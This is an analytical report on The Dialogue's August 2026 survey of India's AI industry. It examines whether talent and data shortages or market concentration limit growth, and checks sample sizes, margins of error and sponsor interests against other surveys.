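# The Dialogue's 2026 survey on what limits India's AI growth: talent, data and market concentration

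## What the report found and what it is about

In August 2026 The Dialogue, a think tank in New Delhi, published a study of competition in India's artificial intelligence industry. It concluded that the main constraints on the industry are India's shortages of people with AI skills and of data in standard formats that developers can combine. The Dialogue considered these bigger constraints than market concentration, where a few firms hold most of a market, or exclusionary conduct by big technology firms, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026), which carried a report by the news agency PTI.

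The Dialogue surveyed 308 respondents for its study, *Competition, Innovation, and Market Structure in India's AI Ecosystem: An Empirical Assessment*. They were startups and developers who build AI products ("AI developers"), businesses that use AI, and consumers. The news agencies PTI and IANS reported the findings on Wednesday 19 August, although Singh (2026), in *The Dialogue Study*, gives the publication date as 20 August.

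The Dialogue works mostly on technology policy. Its founding director, Kazim Rizvi, said in Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018) that "a few frustrated Indians" started it in 2017. Its staff also write a column for SCC Online, a legal news site. The column's introduction, *The Dialogue*, lists their subjects, which include privacy, encryption, e-commerce, online gaming and the liability of internet platforms for what users post.

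### The published results

The figures below for AI developers and businesses come from *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* (2026), the IANS story as published by Free Press Journal. The consumer figures come from Singh.

| Who answered | Share | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 85% | Use public cloud: computing rented over the internet from a provider with many customers |
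| AI developers | 74.5% | See enough choice among providers of compute, the processing power that AI needs |
| AI developers | 96.2% | Rely on open-source tools, which anyone may use and adapt under an open licence |
| AI developers | 62.2% | Rely on open-source tools heavily |
| AI developers | Over 79% | See open-source models as at least a partial substitute for proprietary ones |
| AI developers | 63.2% | Name standardisation as their biggest data problem |
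| AI developers | 15% | Find government-held datasets readily accessible |
| AI developers | 47.2% | Name the availability of talent as a major barrier |
| Businesses | 85% | Report a positive impact from AI |
| Businesses | 61% | Cite better decision-making |
| Businesses | 55% | Report faster delivery |
| Businesses | About 67% | Find the cost of AI reasonable for the benefit |
| Consumers | 79% | Report better digital experiences |
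| Consumers | 74% | Report a better experience where services are integrated |
| Consumers | 62% | Find it easy to switch between services |

The survey found that 85% of AI developers use public cloud. It also found that 85% of businesses say AI has benefited them, but the two results are unrelated.

The press accounts also differ on who gave some of the answers. Free Press Journal attributes the 47.2% figure on talent and the 15% figure on government datasets to AI developers, and the table uses that attribution. Rediff attributes both to "respondents", which could mean all 308.

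Talent and customer adoption of AI products tied as the biggest challenge to competitiveness in the survey, Rediff reported, although The Dialogue's main conclusion mentions only talent. The Dialogue recommended more training in AI skills, more workforce development and easier movement of skilled people.

The complaint about data concerns its usability more than its quantity. Standardisation means putting data into common formats, codes, units and descriptions. Suppose two hospitals record the same illness under different codes, and one gives a patient's age where the other gives a date of birth. A developer must reconcile the two sets of records before training a model on both, and do the same for every hospital added. More records of the same kind only add to that work. This is why The Dialogue suggested that making data usable and accessible could matter as much as increasing its volume.

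According to press accounts, the case against market concentration as a limit on growth rests mainly on the answers about compute and open source. About three-quarters of AI developers see enough choice among compute providers, so The Dialogue inferred that access to providers is not currently a widespread competition constraint, though it said the price of compute would need continued attention.

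The second strand concerns proprietary models, which their owners keep closed and usually sell as paid access over the internet. If a developer can switch to an open model when the owner of a closed one raises its price, the owner has less power over that developer. The Dialogue read the 79% as a sign that open models offer a competitive alternative and may lower barriers for startups. That figure combines developers who see open models as a full substitute with those who see them as only a partial one. Similarly, the 96.2% who rely on open-source tools includes the heavy users, and subtracting them leaves 34% who rely on such tools to a lesser degree.

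Businesses and consumers answered as users of AI, so their answers are mostly about whether the products are worth having. The exception is the finding that 62% of consumers find switching easy, which is relevant to market power because a firm has trouble exploiting customers who can easily leave. Singh noted that consumers were still concerned about how services use their data and about depending on a single company's family of products.

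### The layers of the AI industry

People who study the AI industry picture the inputs to an AI product as a stack in which each layer uses what the layers below it supply. The Competition Commission of India's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (the CCI study), a market study that the national competition authority released in October 2025, divides the stack into eight layers. Four are enough to follow the survey: data, compute, models and applications.

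The business advisory firm IMA India describes a route between training a leading model from scratch and renting one indefinitely from a large foreign company. A firm trains an existing open model further on its own data in Indian languages, then runs the result on computers in India. Sarvam AI, an Indian startup that makes language models, does this across 22 Indian languages.

Sarvam's data layer is the material in those languages, which somebody has to collect, clean and label before a model can learn from it. The compute layer is the hardware, especially the specialised chips known as GPUs, which Sarvam needs for the extra training and every time somebody uses the model. The model layer includes both the open model Sarvam started from, which another organisation trained on a large general collection of text, and the version Sarvam has adapted. The application layer is the product the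 customer uses. If a bank used Sarvam's model in a chatbot that answered questions about loans in Tamil, the chatbot would be the application, and a different startup might well have built it.

The survey results can be grouped by the same layers. Standardisation and government datasets fall under data, public cloud and the choice of provider fall under compute, and the question about substitutes falls under models. Businesses and consumers mostly use AI through applications. Talent affects every layer, because each needs skilled people.

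The Competition Commission of India's survey found that almost 67% of Indian AI startups mainly build applications on top of existing models. Another 20% worked on data, roughly 10% provided compute, and only 3% were developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. The commission's sample had only 50 labs, developers and startups, and 3% of 50 is 1.5, so presumably fewer than 50 answered this question. The four shares would fit 20, 6, 3 and 1 companies out of 30. The industry probably does lean towards applications, but the 3% may be a single company.

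A startup that builds applications rents its computing and gets its models from firms in the other layers. If a few firms controlled those inputs, their power would affect the startup's prices and contract terms, even if none of them sold a rival product.

### The size of the market and the government's programme

India's AI market is growing fast from a small base, though estimates of its size vary considerably. Statista, a data firm cited by the Competition Commission of India, estimates that the market grew from $3.20 billion in 2020 to $6.05 billion in 2024 and forecasts that it will reach $31.94 billion in 2031. Statista puts the world market at $186.43 billion in 2024, which gives India a share of a little over 3%.

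Market Research Future estimates India's AI market at $7.63 billion in 2024 and expects it to reach $131.31 billion by 2032, more than three times Statista's forecast even allowing for the extra year. A joint study by the consultancy BCG and the industry association NASSCOM expected $17–22 billion by 2027. Statista's figures are the ones other publications repeat, such as the Linux Foundation's February 2026 report on open-source AI in India, so finding them in several places doesn't mean that several people measured the market and agreed.

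The government's main instrument is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology with about ₹10,300 crore (₹103 billion) to spend over five years. The Competition Commission of India lists seven parts:

- compute capacity
- an innovation centre
- a platform for datasets
- support for developing applications
- a skills programme called FutureSkills
- finance for startups
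- work on safe and trusted AI

The datasets platform and FutureSkills address the two shortages The Dialogue put first, so its conclusion is directly relevant to how the government should divide this money.

The government also wants India to have its own models, and in a February 2026 document its press office, PIB, described a "sovereign" set of models for Indian languages and public services, which would reduce dependence on foreign ones. The first of these may now exist. Lan (2026), in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, cited Indian media as saying that a series called "Chariot-1" was recently unveiled under the mission, but an opinion piece in Chinese state media is weak evidence for the claim.

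### Why India was asking about competition

The argument over competition in India's digital markets began before the survey. In 2024 the Committee on Digital Competition Law proposed a draft Digital Competition Bill. India's existing competition rules mostly let the authority act after a firm has done harm, while the draft would have set rules for large digital firms in advance. It covered cloud services as well as search engines, social networks and online shops.

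The draft bill stalled. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as "recently withdrawn" in an August 2025 article, whose author held that many of the nine practices the bill targeted can also help competition. Nayyar, who works for the advocacy group IT for Change and favours rules set in advance, wrote in April 2026 that the bill had still not come before Parliament.

The dispute extended to AI. Nayyar argued that large language models need so much data, compute and energy that they suit companies that are already rich, and that the cost of building them is the biggest obstacle for startups that want to enter. The cloud computing market also gave some reason for concern, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 65% of it in India in 2024, according to figures in the CCI study.

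The commission announced that study in April 2024 and published it in October 2025. It was concerned about possible concentration along the AI supply chain, and it listed data, talent, compute and the cost of cloud services among the potential barriers to entry. It proposed mild remedies, asking firms to audit their own AI systems and be more open about how they use them. It also promised to hold workshops and build up its own technical expertise.

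Nayyar thought this far too weak for a market with such clear signs of consolidation. Rizvi and his colleague Bhoomika Agarwal disagreed in Deccan Chronicle's *Charting India’s AI Future*, welcoming the commission's preference for "soft law" and calling static rules ill-suited to fast-changing digital markets. The Dialogue's survey bears on this disagreement because the case for binding large suppliers in advance is stronger if a few of them are holding Indian developers back. A competition law would do little if the main problems are skills and badly organised data, which call for training and better datasets.

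## How to check who was asked and what each percentage means

The Dialogue drew a conclusion about India's whole AI industry from the answers of 308 people. How well those answers support the conclusion depends on how The Dialogue found the 308, how many were AI developers, what it asked them, whether they could choose several answers, and who paid for the work. Neither Singh nor the news agencies PTI and IANS reported any of this. The full report may well cover it, probably in a chapter on methods or an appendix with the questionnaire, so it is the best place to start for anyone who has a copy. Readers without one can use the published percentages to narrow down the size of each group, because only certain group sizes can produce a given percentage.

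### How The Dialogue found its respondents

To draw a random sample, researchers start with a list of everyone they want to study and select people from it at random. That is hard to do for Indian AI developers because many work in small, new companies and some work alone, so no single list is likely to cover them all. The Dialogue probably reached them some other way, such as through its own contacts, an industry association, events or a market research firm's panel of volunteers.

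Each route brings in a different kind of developer. A founder who attends policy events in Delhi probably has investors and staff, and would face hiring problems sooner than someone building alone. Developers who came through a cloud company's startup programme would already have chosen that company, and might see little wrong with the range of providers. How many developers The Dialogue invited matters too. If it had invited 2,000 and 106 had replied, the results would describe the 5% who cared enough about the subject to answer.

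A survey of working developers also misses the ones who failed. If a startup closed in 2025 because it couldn't pay for computing, or because a large rival gave away a competing product with its cloud service, its founder is unlikely to appear in a 2026 survey of AI developers. Such surveys therefore tend to understate the problems that drive companies out of business. A shortage of skilled staff seems more likely to slow a company than to close it, though a lack of customers can close one.

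IANS described the businesses surveyed as ones using AI, so the group would also leave out any firm that tried AI, got nothing from it and stopped. That makes it less surprising that 85% of the businesses reported a positive impact.

### How many people each percentage covers

IANS, in Free Press Journal, described the 47.2% who named talent as AI developers, while PTI, in Rediff, called them "respondents". Singh used "respondents" for both this group and the 74.5% who see enough choice of compute.

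Neither the 47.2% on talent nor the 74.5% can be a percentage of all 308 people surveyed. Out of 308, 145 people would be 47.1% and 146 would be 47.4%, while 229 would be 74.4% and 230 would be 74.7%. Unless many people skipped both questions, these are percentages of AI developers, as IANS reported.

The same method gives a likely number of developers. Four of the published figures have a decimal place and fit a group of 106 exactly:

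- 50 of 106 is 47.2%, the share who named talent
- 67 of 106 is 63.2%, the share who named data standardisation
- 79 of 106 is 74.5%, the share who see enough choice of compute
- 102 of 106 is 96.2%, the share who rely on open-source tools

Of the group sizes up to 308, only 106 and 212 can produce all four developer percentages, and 106 is the better guess. 212 also fits because doubling both the group and the count leaves each percentage unchanged. But with 212 developers, all four counts would have to be even (100, 134, 158 and 204), which has about a 1 in 16 chance of happening by luck. A group of 106 is also close to a third of 308, which is what The Dialogue would have got by aiming for roughly equal numbers of developers, businesses and consumers.

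One figure, the 62.2% who rely heavily on open-source tools, doesn't quite fit a group of 106. It would be 66 people, but 66 of 106 is 62.26%, which rounds to 62.3%. The Dialogue may have cut off the last digit instead of rounding it, or added two shares that it had already rounded. If 35 developers had said their reliance was "high" and 31 had said "very high", the shares would be 33.0% and 29.2%, which add up to 62.2%. A group of 212 has the same problem, so the mismatch doesn't help to show whether the group was 106 or 212.

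All of this is inferred from rounding and assumes that the same number of developers answered every question. If the report states a base, the number of people a percentage is calculated from, that number should replace 106 here and in everything derived from 106.

Readers can't work out the size of the business and consumer groups this way, because the press reported their results in whole percentages. Any group of 100 or more can produce any whole percentage, so those figures rule out almost no group sizes. If there were 106 developers, the other two groups had 202 people between them.

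### How far chance could move the results

Even a properly random sample would differ a little from the industry it came from. The usual measure of this is the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave a particular answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked. The square root is the typical distance between a random sample's result and the true figure. It is multiplied by 1.96 because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 times that distance of the true figure.

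For the finding on talent, p is 0.472 and 1 − p is 0.528. Their product is 0.249. Dividing that by 106 gives 0.00235, and the square root is 0.0485. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. If the 106 developers were a random sample, the share of all Indian AI developers who see talent as a major barrier would probably be between about 38% and 57%.

| Finding among AI developers | Published share | People, if 106 answered | Margin with 106 | Margin with 212 |
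|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent is a major barrier | 47.2% | 50 | ±9.5 points | ±6.7 points |
| Rely heavily on open-source tools | 62.2% | 66 | ±9.2 points | ±6.5 points |
| Standardisation is the biggest data problem | 63.2% | 67 | ±9.2 points | ±6.5 points |
| Enough choice of compute providers | 74.5% | 79 | ±8.3 points | ±5.9 points |
| Rely on open-source tools | 96.2% | 102 | ±3.6 points | ±2.6 points |

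The margins shrink slowly as a survey grows, because n is inside the square root. The Dialogue would have needed four times as many developers (424) to halve them. The formula is less reliable for shares close to 0% or 100%, so the last row is only a rough guide.

Even allowing for the margins of error, a random sample of 106 developers would support the conclusion that most see enough choice of compute and nearly all use open-source tools. The ranking of the barriers is much less certain. Talent and customer adoption tied for first, and a second sample of the same size could easily have put either one several points ahead.

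These margins cover only random sampling error. They assume that every developer in India had the same chance of being in the survey, and skewed recruitment can cause a larger error that the margins don't include. For example, a third of India's AI developers might work in growing companies, where 60% see talent as a major barrier, and the other two-thirds in companies that aren't hiring, where 30% do. The true share would then be 40%. A survey that recruited mainly at industry events and drew two-thirds of its sample from growing companies would get 50%, even if it asked ten times as many people at those events.

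If The Dialogue did not choose the developers it surveyed at random, 9.5 points is best treated as the minimum uncertainty in the finding on talent. The true figure could be much larger, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how the developers ended up in the survey.

### What the questions let people answer

The two press agencies also described the questions differently. IANS reported that 63.2% of AI developers identified standardisation as their "biggest" data-related hurdle, while PTI reported that 63.2% cited it. If each developer had to choose one data problem, 67 out of 106 chose standardisation and only 39 chose anything else. If developers could choose several, another problem, such as a lack of data, might have got 60%, and the gap between the two would be smaller than the margin of error.

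The Dialogue probably let developers name more than one barrier, because talent and customer adoption were each named by 50 of the 106 developers. If each developer could name only one, just 6 would be left for every other barrier on the list, which is possible but less likely. If several answers were allowed, 56 developers left talent out even though they could have named it alongside other barriers. The result would also show how widespread the talent problem is but very little about how severe it is, since a developer who had lost a year to failed hiring would count the same as one who found salaries a bit high.

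PTI called talent a "significant" barrier and IANS called it a "major" one. If the survey's scale ran from "minor" through "significant" to "major", these would be different answers.

The 63.2% and 47.2% figures come from different questions, the first about data and the second about competitiveness in general, so they can't be used to rank the developers' problems. A developer could call standardisation their worst data problem and still consider data a small part of their difficulties.

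The most important detail to check in the questionnaire is whether it listed market concentration as a possible barrier. Neither agency reported what share of developers named concentration, or the conduct of big technology firms, as a barrier. If the questionnaire listed them, that share should appear beside the 47.2%, and it would be the survey's most direct evidence for The Dialogue's claim. If it didn't, developers couldn't choose them, so their absence from the top of the ranking doesn't show that developers considered them unimportant.

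A ranking like this can reverse when a different organisation asks different people. In the same month, IPPR's *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026) reported that businesses in Britain see big technology companies' market power as a bigger obstacle than a shortage of finance or talent. Britain is a different market, so the poll doesn't contradict The Dialogue's survey.

The percentages for businesses and consumers are ambiguous in a different way. Singh wrote that 85% of businesses reported positive outcomes, "with 61% noting better decision-making". The 61% could be a share of all the businesses surveyed or only of the 85%, in which case about 52% of all the businesses noted better decision-making. Similarly, if the 74% of consumers who liked integrated services are a share of the 79% who reported better experiences, they are about 58% of all the consumers surveyed.

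### The two surveys used for comparison

Two other surveys asked Indian AI companies about some of the same subjects, and both have their own limits.

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) had the Management Development Institute in Gurgaon, a business school near Delhi, collect and analyse the data for its study. The institute drew respondents from a database it built of people and organisations with a stake in AI. It used questionnaires, interviews and group discussions, then checked its findings with participants. The study had 106 respondents, the same as the likely number of developers in The Dialogue's survey, but only 50 of the CCI's respondents were labs, technology firms, startups, independent developers or researchers. The rest were 30 companies that use AI, 11 experts on competition law and policy, 5 suppliers of inputs such as data or computing, 5 AI development platforms,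 4 investors and 1 industry association.

The Dialogue's report gives most of its startup results as percentages without the number of respondents, which can't be 50. With 50 people, each person would count for 2 percentage points, so every percentage would be even, but the report includes startup figures of 27% and 37%. The only group size up to 50 that fits is 41, which gives the 76%, 88%, 66%, 78%, 27%, 37%, 32% and 22% in the report's summary. Startup figures of 68% and 61% would then be 28 and 25 companies. Perhaps 41 of the 50 respondents were startups and the other 9 were labs or researchers, or perhaps 9 people skipped these questions.

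The number of companies answering also seems to change from one question to the next. The commission's figure of almost 67% for startups that mainly build applications doesn't fit a total of 41, because 27 companies would be 66% and 28 would be 68%. Among the companies that use AI, 69% told the commission they used it to forecast demand, 24% to forecast prices and 21% to forecast stock. Those percentages fit 29 companies, although 30 took part, so one probably left the question blank. Small gaps like this are common in surveys and are a reason to treat The Dialogue's 106 with some caution too.

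In February 2026, the Indian venture capital firm Activate published a survey of 244 people who build AI products. They were chief technology officers, developers and founders, according to Open Source For You's *India Talks Open Source But Runs On Closed AI APIs*, which did not report how Activate recruited them. Activate's *How India's Top CTOs Are Using AI* describes them as "mostly early-stage founders and developers". It reports a later survey of senior technology leaders at 77 established companies, such as the online retailer Meesho and the payments company Pine Labs. The survey of 244 therefore represents young companies better than the large ones that employ many of India's engineers.

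Some of Activate's percentages measure deployments or computing capacity rather than people. Open Source For You reported that 74% of "deployments", meaning AI systems in actual use, rely on proprietary Western models. If Activate counted systems, a company running five would have five times the weight of a company running one, and the 74% could not be compared directly with a percentage of developers. Activate's GPU figures are shares of computing capacity, so a few heavy users could account for much of the result.

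| | The Dialogue | CCI study | Activate survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collected the answers | A think tank | A business school, for the competition authority | A venture capital firm |
| All respondents | 308 | 106 | 244 |
| People or firms building AI | Probably 106 | 50, of whom 41 seem to be behind most startup figures | 244 |
| Largest margin for builders, if the sample were random | ±9.5 points | ±15.3 points | ±6.3 points |

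Comparing two surveys means accounting for both margins of error. For a figure near 50%, chance alone could make The Dialogue's result differ from the commission's by up to about 18 points, and from Activate's by up to about 11. Gaps smaller than these are not evidence that the surveys found different things. Larger gaps might still reflect who took part, because Activate's early-stage founders and the commission's database of stakeholders come from different populations.

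### Who paid, and what they wanted to know

A sponsor can usually influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the subject, the people asked and the possible answers, and by deciding which results go in the press release.

The 2026 survey's funding is worth checking because SOMO's investigation *Big Tech Lobbying in India* found that large technology firms had paid for think tanks, consultancies and events during the fight over the Digital Competition Bill. In one example, the International Center for Law & Economics warned India against copying Europe's rules for large platforms without disclosing that it receives money from Amazon and Meta. SOMO is a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies and campaigns against the power of large technology firms, and it relied partly on an unnamed researcher who had worked on the bill. The investigation did not name The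 Dialogue, so it is not evidence of who funded the survey.

In December 2024 The Dialogue published a survey on the effects of the Digital Competition Bill and used the results to argue against blanket rules. Of the more than 300 participants, 96% were small or medium-sized businesses. KNN India's *Survey Claims MSMEs’ Fear Reduced Ad Spend Under Digital Competition Bill* (2024) reported that 71.6% feared losing advertising reach if the law restricted targeted advertising, and that 47.7% of the small businesses expected to work less efficiently if it banned bundled services. People asked how a ban would harm them will mostly describe harms, and KNN India reported no results on whether large platforms had treated these businesses unfairly. The 2026 survey's results also fit The Dialogue's view. That could be because the view is right about Indian digital markets, or because The Dialogue tends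 to ask questions that suit it. Readers would need the questionnaires to tell which.

Sponsors of surveys with opposing results also have interests. Editorji's *New Data Shows Big Tech Lock-In Is Limiting Consumer Choice* (2026) describes a survey of 500 urban internet users that a group of Indian companies commissioned from the research firm Kantar. The survey found that consumers were concerned about how hard it is to switch between services, whereas 62% of consumers in The Dialogue's survey found switching easy. Companies that compete with large platforms, or depend on them, would benefit from the Kantar result.

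The Competition Commission of India commissioned its own study, presumably with public money. A competition authority has some reason to find competition problems, since they justify its powers and budget, but the commission proposed mild remedies, which suggests that this had little influence. Respondents had interests too. A startup might use a regulator's survey to complain about its suppliers, and a large technology firm would be careful about what it told an authority that can fine it. The commission took no responsibility for the accuracy of the data and said it had assumed that participants' information was correct and not misleading.

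Activate makes its money from the startups it invests in, and a widely read survey can help it attract founders. According to Open Source For You, Activate argued that building computing infrastructure to train models makes less sense every month when a startup can pay to use somebody else's model. That advice would suit an investor whose companies mostly build applications, but would be awkward for one that had backed a company training its own models. A list of Activate's investments, with the number of those companies that were among the 244, would help readers judge how much the firm's interests shaped its results.

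## Testing the finding on talent, and the customer barrier that tied with it

Rediff reported that customer adoption tied with talent as the top barrier in The Dialogue's survey, but Free Press Journal and Singh gave only the talent figure. Customer adoption presumably means customers' willingness to take up AI products.

The same answers would also have supported the headline that Indian AI startups find it about as hard to win customers as to hire staff. That would point to different policies, because a training programme does little for a startup that has good engineers but no customers.

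The survey probably missed startups that had closed, and a startup is more likely to close for lack of customers than for lack of staff. If The Dialogue had reached the founders of closed startups, customer adoption might well have ranked above talent.

It would help to know how many developers named both barriers. If 50 of 106 developers named each one and the two answers were unrelated, about 24 would have named both (50 × 50 / 106). A much smaller overlap would suggest that the developers who named talent mostly have customers and need more people to serve them. If the overlap were much larger, it would suggest that many respondents were young companies struggling on many fronts, or that they selected most of the options.

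### How India can have so many engineers and still lack AI staff

India has the world's second-largest annual supply of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to the Competition Commission of India. Yet 66% of the startups in the commission's survey said skilled AI workers were "not easily available" and another 15% said "rarely available". Only 12% called them somewhat accessible. The commission attributed this to a shortage of higher-order skills, and said companies have little trouble filling basic posts.

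"AI talent" covers jobs that have little in common. The most basic skill is using AI tools at work. Business Standard's *AI literacy* (2026) describes Indian professionals using AI for research, writing, data analysis and routine tasks, which takes some judgement about the output and some care with private information. An accountant could probably learn enough in a few weeks. Many of the people who need these skills work for companies that buy AI products, so a skills shortage hurts AI startups mainly by making customers harder to win.

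Running an AI system in production, for real customers every day, takes much more experience. A competent programmer might need only a week to build a demonstration of a chatbot that answers questions in Tamil about a bank's loans. After the launch, somebody has to check the chatbot's answers against the bank's current interest rates and notice when an update to the underlying model changes those answers. The same person may also have to keep down the cost of each conversation, stop the chatbot from revealing one customer's details to another, and have a fallback ready in case the model's supplier has an outage.

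Open Source For You quoted Activate on India's shortage: "The talent bottleneck isn't in ML engineering. It's in AI ops." Machine-learning (ML) engineers build and train models, while AI operations staff keep finished systems working. Activate's view fits the companies it surveyed. Only 13% customise or train their own models, and most of the rest pay to use somebody else's, so they have little need for people who can train them. Sarvam, which does train models, might well give a different answer.

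Demand for operations staff will probably grow. In Activate's survey, 62% planned to adopt agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. Activate warned that these are the most expensive and failure-prone way to use AI. If each step works 98% of the time and nothing catches the failures, a 20-step task succeeds only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Operations staff have to find out which steps fail and add checks.

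Frontier research, which produces new methods and the most capable models, needs far fewer people, but with rarer training. In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Suri (2025) sorted AI workers into three tiers: cutting-edge researchers at the top, application developers and experts in particular fields in the middle, and project managers and people who install existing systems at the bottom. By most estimates, he wrote, India's AI workers are mostly in the bottom tier.

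Suri also saw a strength in India's developer community on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. India's community is the second largest there, and he cited a forecast that it would overtake the American one by 2028. This is good evidence that India has many programmers, but weaker evidence of how many could keep a bank's chatbot running.

Because "talent" can mean any of this, the same study can produce opposite headlines. On 1 July 2026 the consultancy Aon published a study of Indian employers. Business Today's *India tops global AI talent, but trails in meaningful outcomes* (2026) led with the strength of India's workforce, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Adoption Grows in India, but Workforce Readiness Still Lags* (2026) with its weakness. A country can have many people with technical skills but few companies whose staff know how to put AI to use.

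Degrees are a poor guide to what people can do at work. Outlook India's *Only 8.25% Of Indian Graduates Work In Jobs Matching Their Qualifications* (2026) reports that figure from NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, which pointed to gaps in practical skills and industry exposure. The figure covers all graduates, so the share for engineers could be quite different. But it shows how employers could complain of a shortage while millions of graduates look for better jobs.

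### Whether the talent problem has eased

In the Competition Commission of India's survey, 61% of startups named talent as a barrier to entry. The Dialogue's figure of 47.2% is about 14 points lower, but the difference does not necessarily mean that hiring became easier between the two surveys.

The samples are too small to show that. The margin of error for the difference between two surveys combines the uncertainty of both:

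margin = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

For the commission, p₁ is 0.61 and n₁ is 41, the number of startups most of its figures seem to be based on, so the first term is 0.0058. For The Dialogue, p₂ is 0.472 and n₂ is 106, so the second term is 0.0024. The two terms add up to about 0.0082, and the square root of that is 0.090. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 18 points.

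So even if both samples were random, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 31 points to a rise of about 4. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in eight. Assuming 212 developers instead of 106 reduces the margin to about 16 points, which is still larger than the gap.

The questions also differed. The commission asked what keeps startups and smaller companies from competing with established firms, while The Dialogue asked about barriers to competitiveness. An established developer might see hiring as a serious obstacle for newcomers but a manageable one for itself.

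The commission's results support The Dialogue's claim that talent is a widespread problem, but they give much less support to ranking it first. Data availability came first in the commission's survey at 68%, talent and the cost of cloud services tied at 61%, and the cost of computing facilities (59%) and access to funding (56%) were just behind. With 41 startups, those shares are 28, 25, 25, 24 and 23 companies, so two or three different answers could have reordered most of the list.

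The commission's figures also distinguish between having trouble hiring and seeing talent as a barrier to entry. About 33 of the 41 startups said skilled people were hard to find, but only 25 named talent as a barrier. At least 8 therefore had trouble hiring but didn't see talent as a barrier. Perhaps they trained their existing staff, as many companies told the commission they did, or bought services that meant they didn't need the missing skills. Likewise, the share of developers who find hiring difficult could be much larger than The Dialogue's 47.2%.

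### Hiring, pay and emigration

Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reported that AI jobs' share of all hiring through LinkedIn in India rose in each of the past six years except 2022, which suggests that demand for AI staff has been growing. India also ranked second to the United States in two of the article's three categories of talent scores. The scores suggested that market demand was driving the growth of India's AI talent more than advances in science and research were.

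AI's share could rise without any increase in the number of AI jobs if companies cut other hiring. LinkedIn also covers mostly professional jobs, and employers may have started putting "AI" in the titles of posts they would have advertised anyway. Still, a steady rise over several years is hard to explain by relabelling alone. The Competition Commission of India also cited a forecast by BCG and NASSCOM that demand for AI talent in India will grow by 15% a year until 2027, which compounds to about 52% over three years.

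Pay would be the best test of whether the shortage is severe. If employers are competing for too few people, salaries for AI operations staff should be rising faster than salaries for other software engineers. If those salaries aren't rising faster, startups may have more trouble finding money than finding candidates.

Money may be part of the problem. The commission described AI professionals as expensive as well as hard to find, and 83% of the startups it surveyed had put their own funds into the business. Half said the next round of funding was not easily available, and another 13% said it rarely was. A founder who pays salaries out of savings has to compete for engineers with Indian IT companies and with foreign companies' technology offices in India. When such a founder says talent isn't available, the reason may be that nobody suitable will work for what the startup can pay.

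This makes it harder to treat talent and market concentration as rival explanations, as The Dialogue did. Suri began his paper by warning that data, capital, talent and research were becoming concentrated in a few firms and even fewer countries. If large companies can outbid startups for engineers, startups will experience and report those companies' financial power as a hiring problem.

Emigration mostly affects research. According to Suri, people who go on to do cutting-edge AI research often take their first degree in India, then leave for postgraduate study and end up working in the United States or Europe. He cited data from MacroPolo, a research group that tracks where leading AI researchers study and work. In 2019 nearly all the Indian researchers it covered had gone abroad, but by 2022 almost 20% had stayed in India.

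That is a real improvement, though about four in five still left, and the figures are now four years old. In *India's AI playbook*, Ray (2026) still described a high "brain drain" to Western economies, along with recent measures to keep people in India and attract others. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published the report with support from the Indian embassy in Washington. Given the embassy's support, Ray had little reason to exaggerate the losses, so the report's account of them is fairly credible.

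Emigration probably explains little of the 47.2% in The Dialogue's survey. Most Indian AI startups build applications on existing models, and a company that makes software for clinics or shops rarely needs someone who can design a new model. Losing researchers matters much more to the government's aim of having Indian models.

In Economic Survey 2025-26's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the government's own economists argued that competing at the frontier of AI would be prohibitively expensive and that India should put its resources into AI for particular sectors. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts similarly called wider adoption India's more immediate concern. A strategy like this needs many more people who can build and run applications, and relatively few researchers.

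### What AI coding tools do to the demand for staff

AI tools now do much of the routine programming that companies used to give to junior engineers. Indian AI builders use them too. Among the companies in Activate's survey, OpenAI and Anthropic supply the leading tools for both text and code.

Suri warned in February 2025 that many Indian engineering graduates would be unable to compete with AI on basic coding tasks unless their training improved. Economic Survey 2025-26 went further, arguing that India's IT industry grew by doing work that foreign companies found cheaper to send abroad, and that some of those companies may no longer need to send it.

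The same economists looked for early signs in the United States, on the theory that India will follow a similar path some years later. They studied employment of non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. After December 2022, as generative AI tools came into wide use, employment in these services rose less for a given increase in economic output than it had before. They found no comparable change in the rest of the private sector.

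They were careful not to claim that AI caused the change, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could explain some of it. Their data also stop in July 2025. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the effect on programmers today could be larger than the data show.

With these tools, Indian startups probably need fewer people but more skill from each. Suppose a startup once employed six junior programmers and two senior engineers. With AI writing most of the code, it might manage with three senior engineers who decide what to build, check the result and keep it running. It would employ five fewer people but have one more hard-to-fill post. A shortage of talent could therefore remain a leading complaint even as total demand for programmers falls.

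This is also a risk for training policy, because a course in entry-level coding could leave more people looking for disappearing jobs without making experienced engineers easier to find.

### What training and easier movement could achieve

The government was already planning more of the training that The Dialogue recommended. On 15 August, four days before press reports of the survey, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that more than ten million young people would receive AI training over the coming year.

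Earlier that month the skills minister, Jayant Chaudhary, told parliament that the government had not done "a specific assessment of demand for AI-related skills" or of the current workforce gap, according to Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026). Without one, nobody can say how many operations engineers India lacks. The Dialogue's survey doesn't provide that number either, because it counted the companies that were short of talent, not the people they were missing.

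Chaudhary's answer did include results for AI courses under PMKVY 4.0, the government's main scheme for short-term job training. By 30 June 2026, 53,449 people had enrolled in courses for AI jobs.

| Job the course prepares for | Enrolled | Share certified | Approximate number certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data quality analyst | 15,469 | 31.9% | 4,930 |
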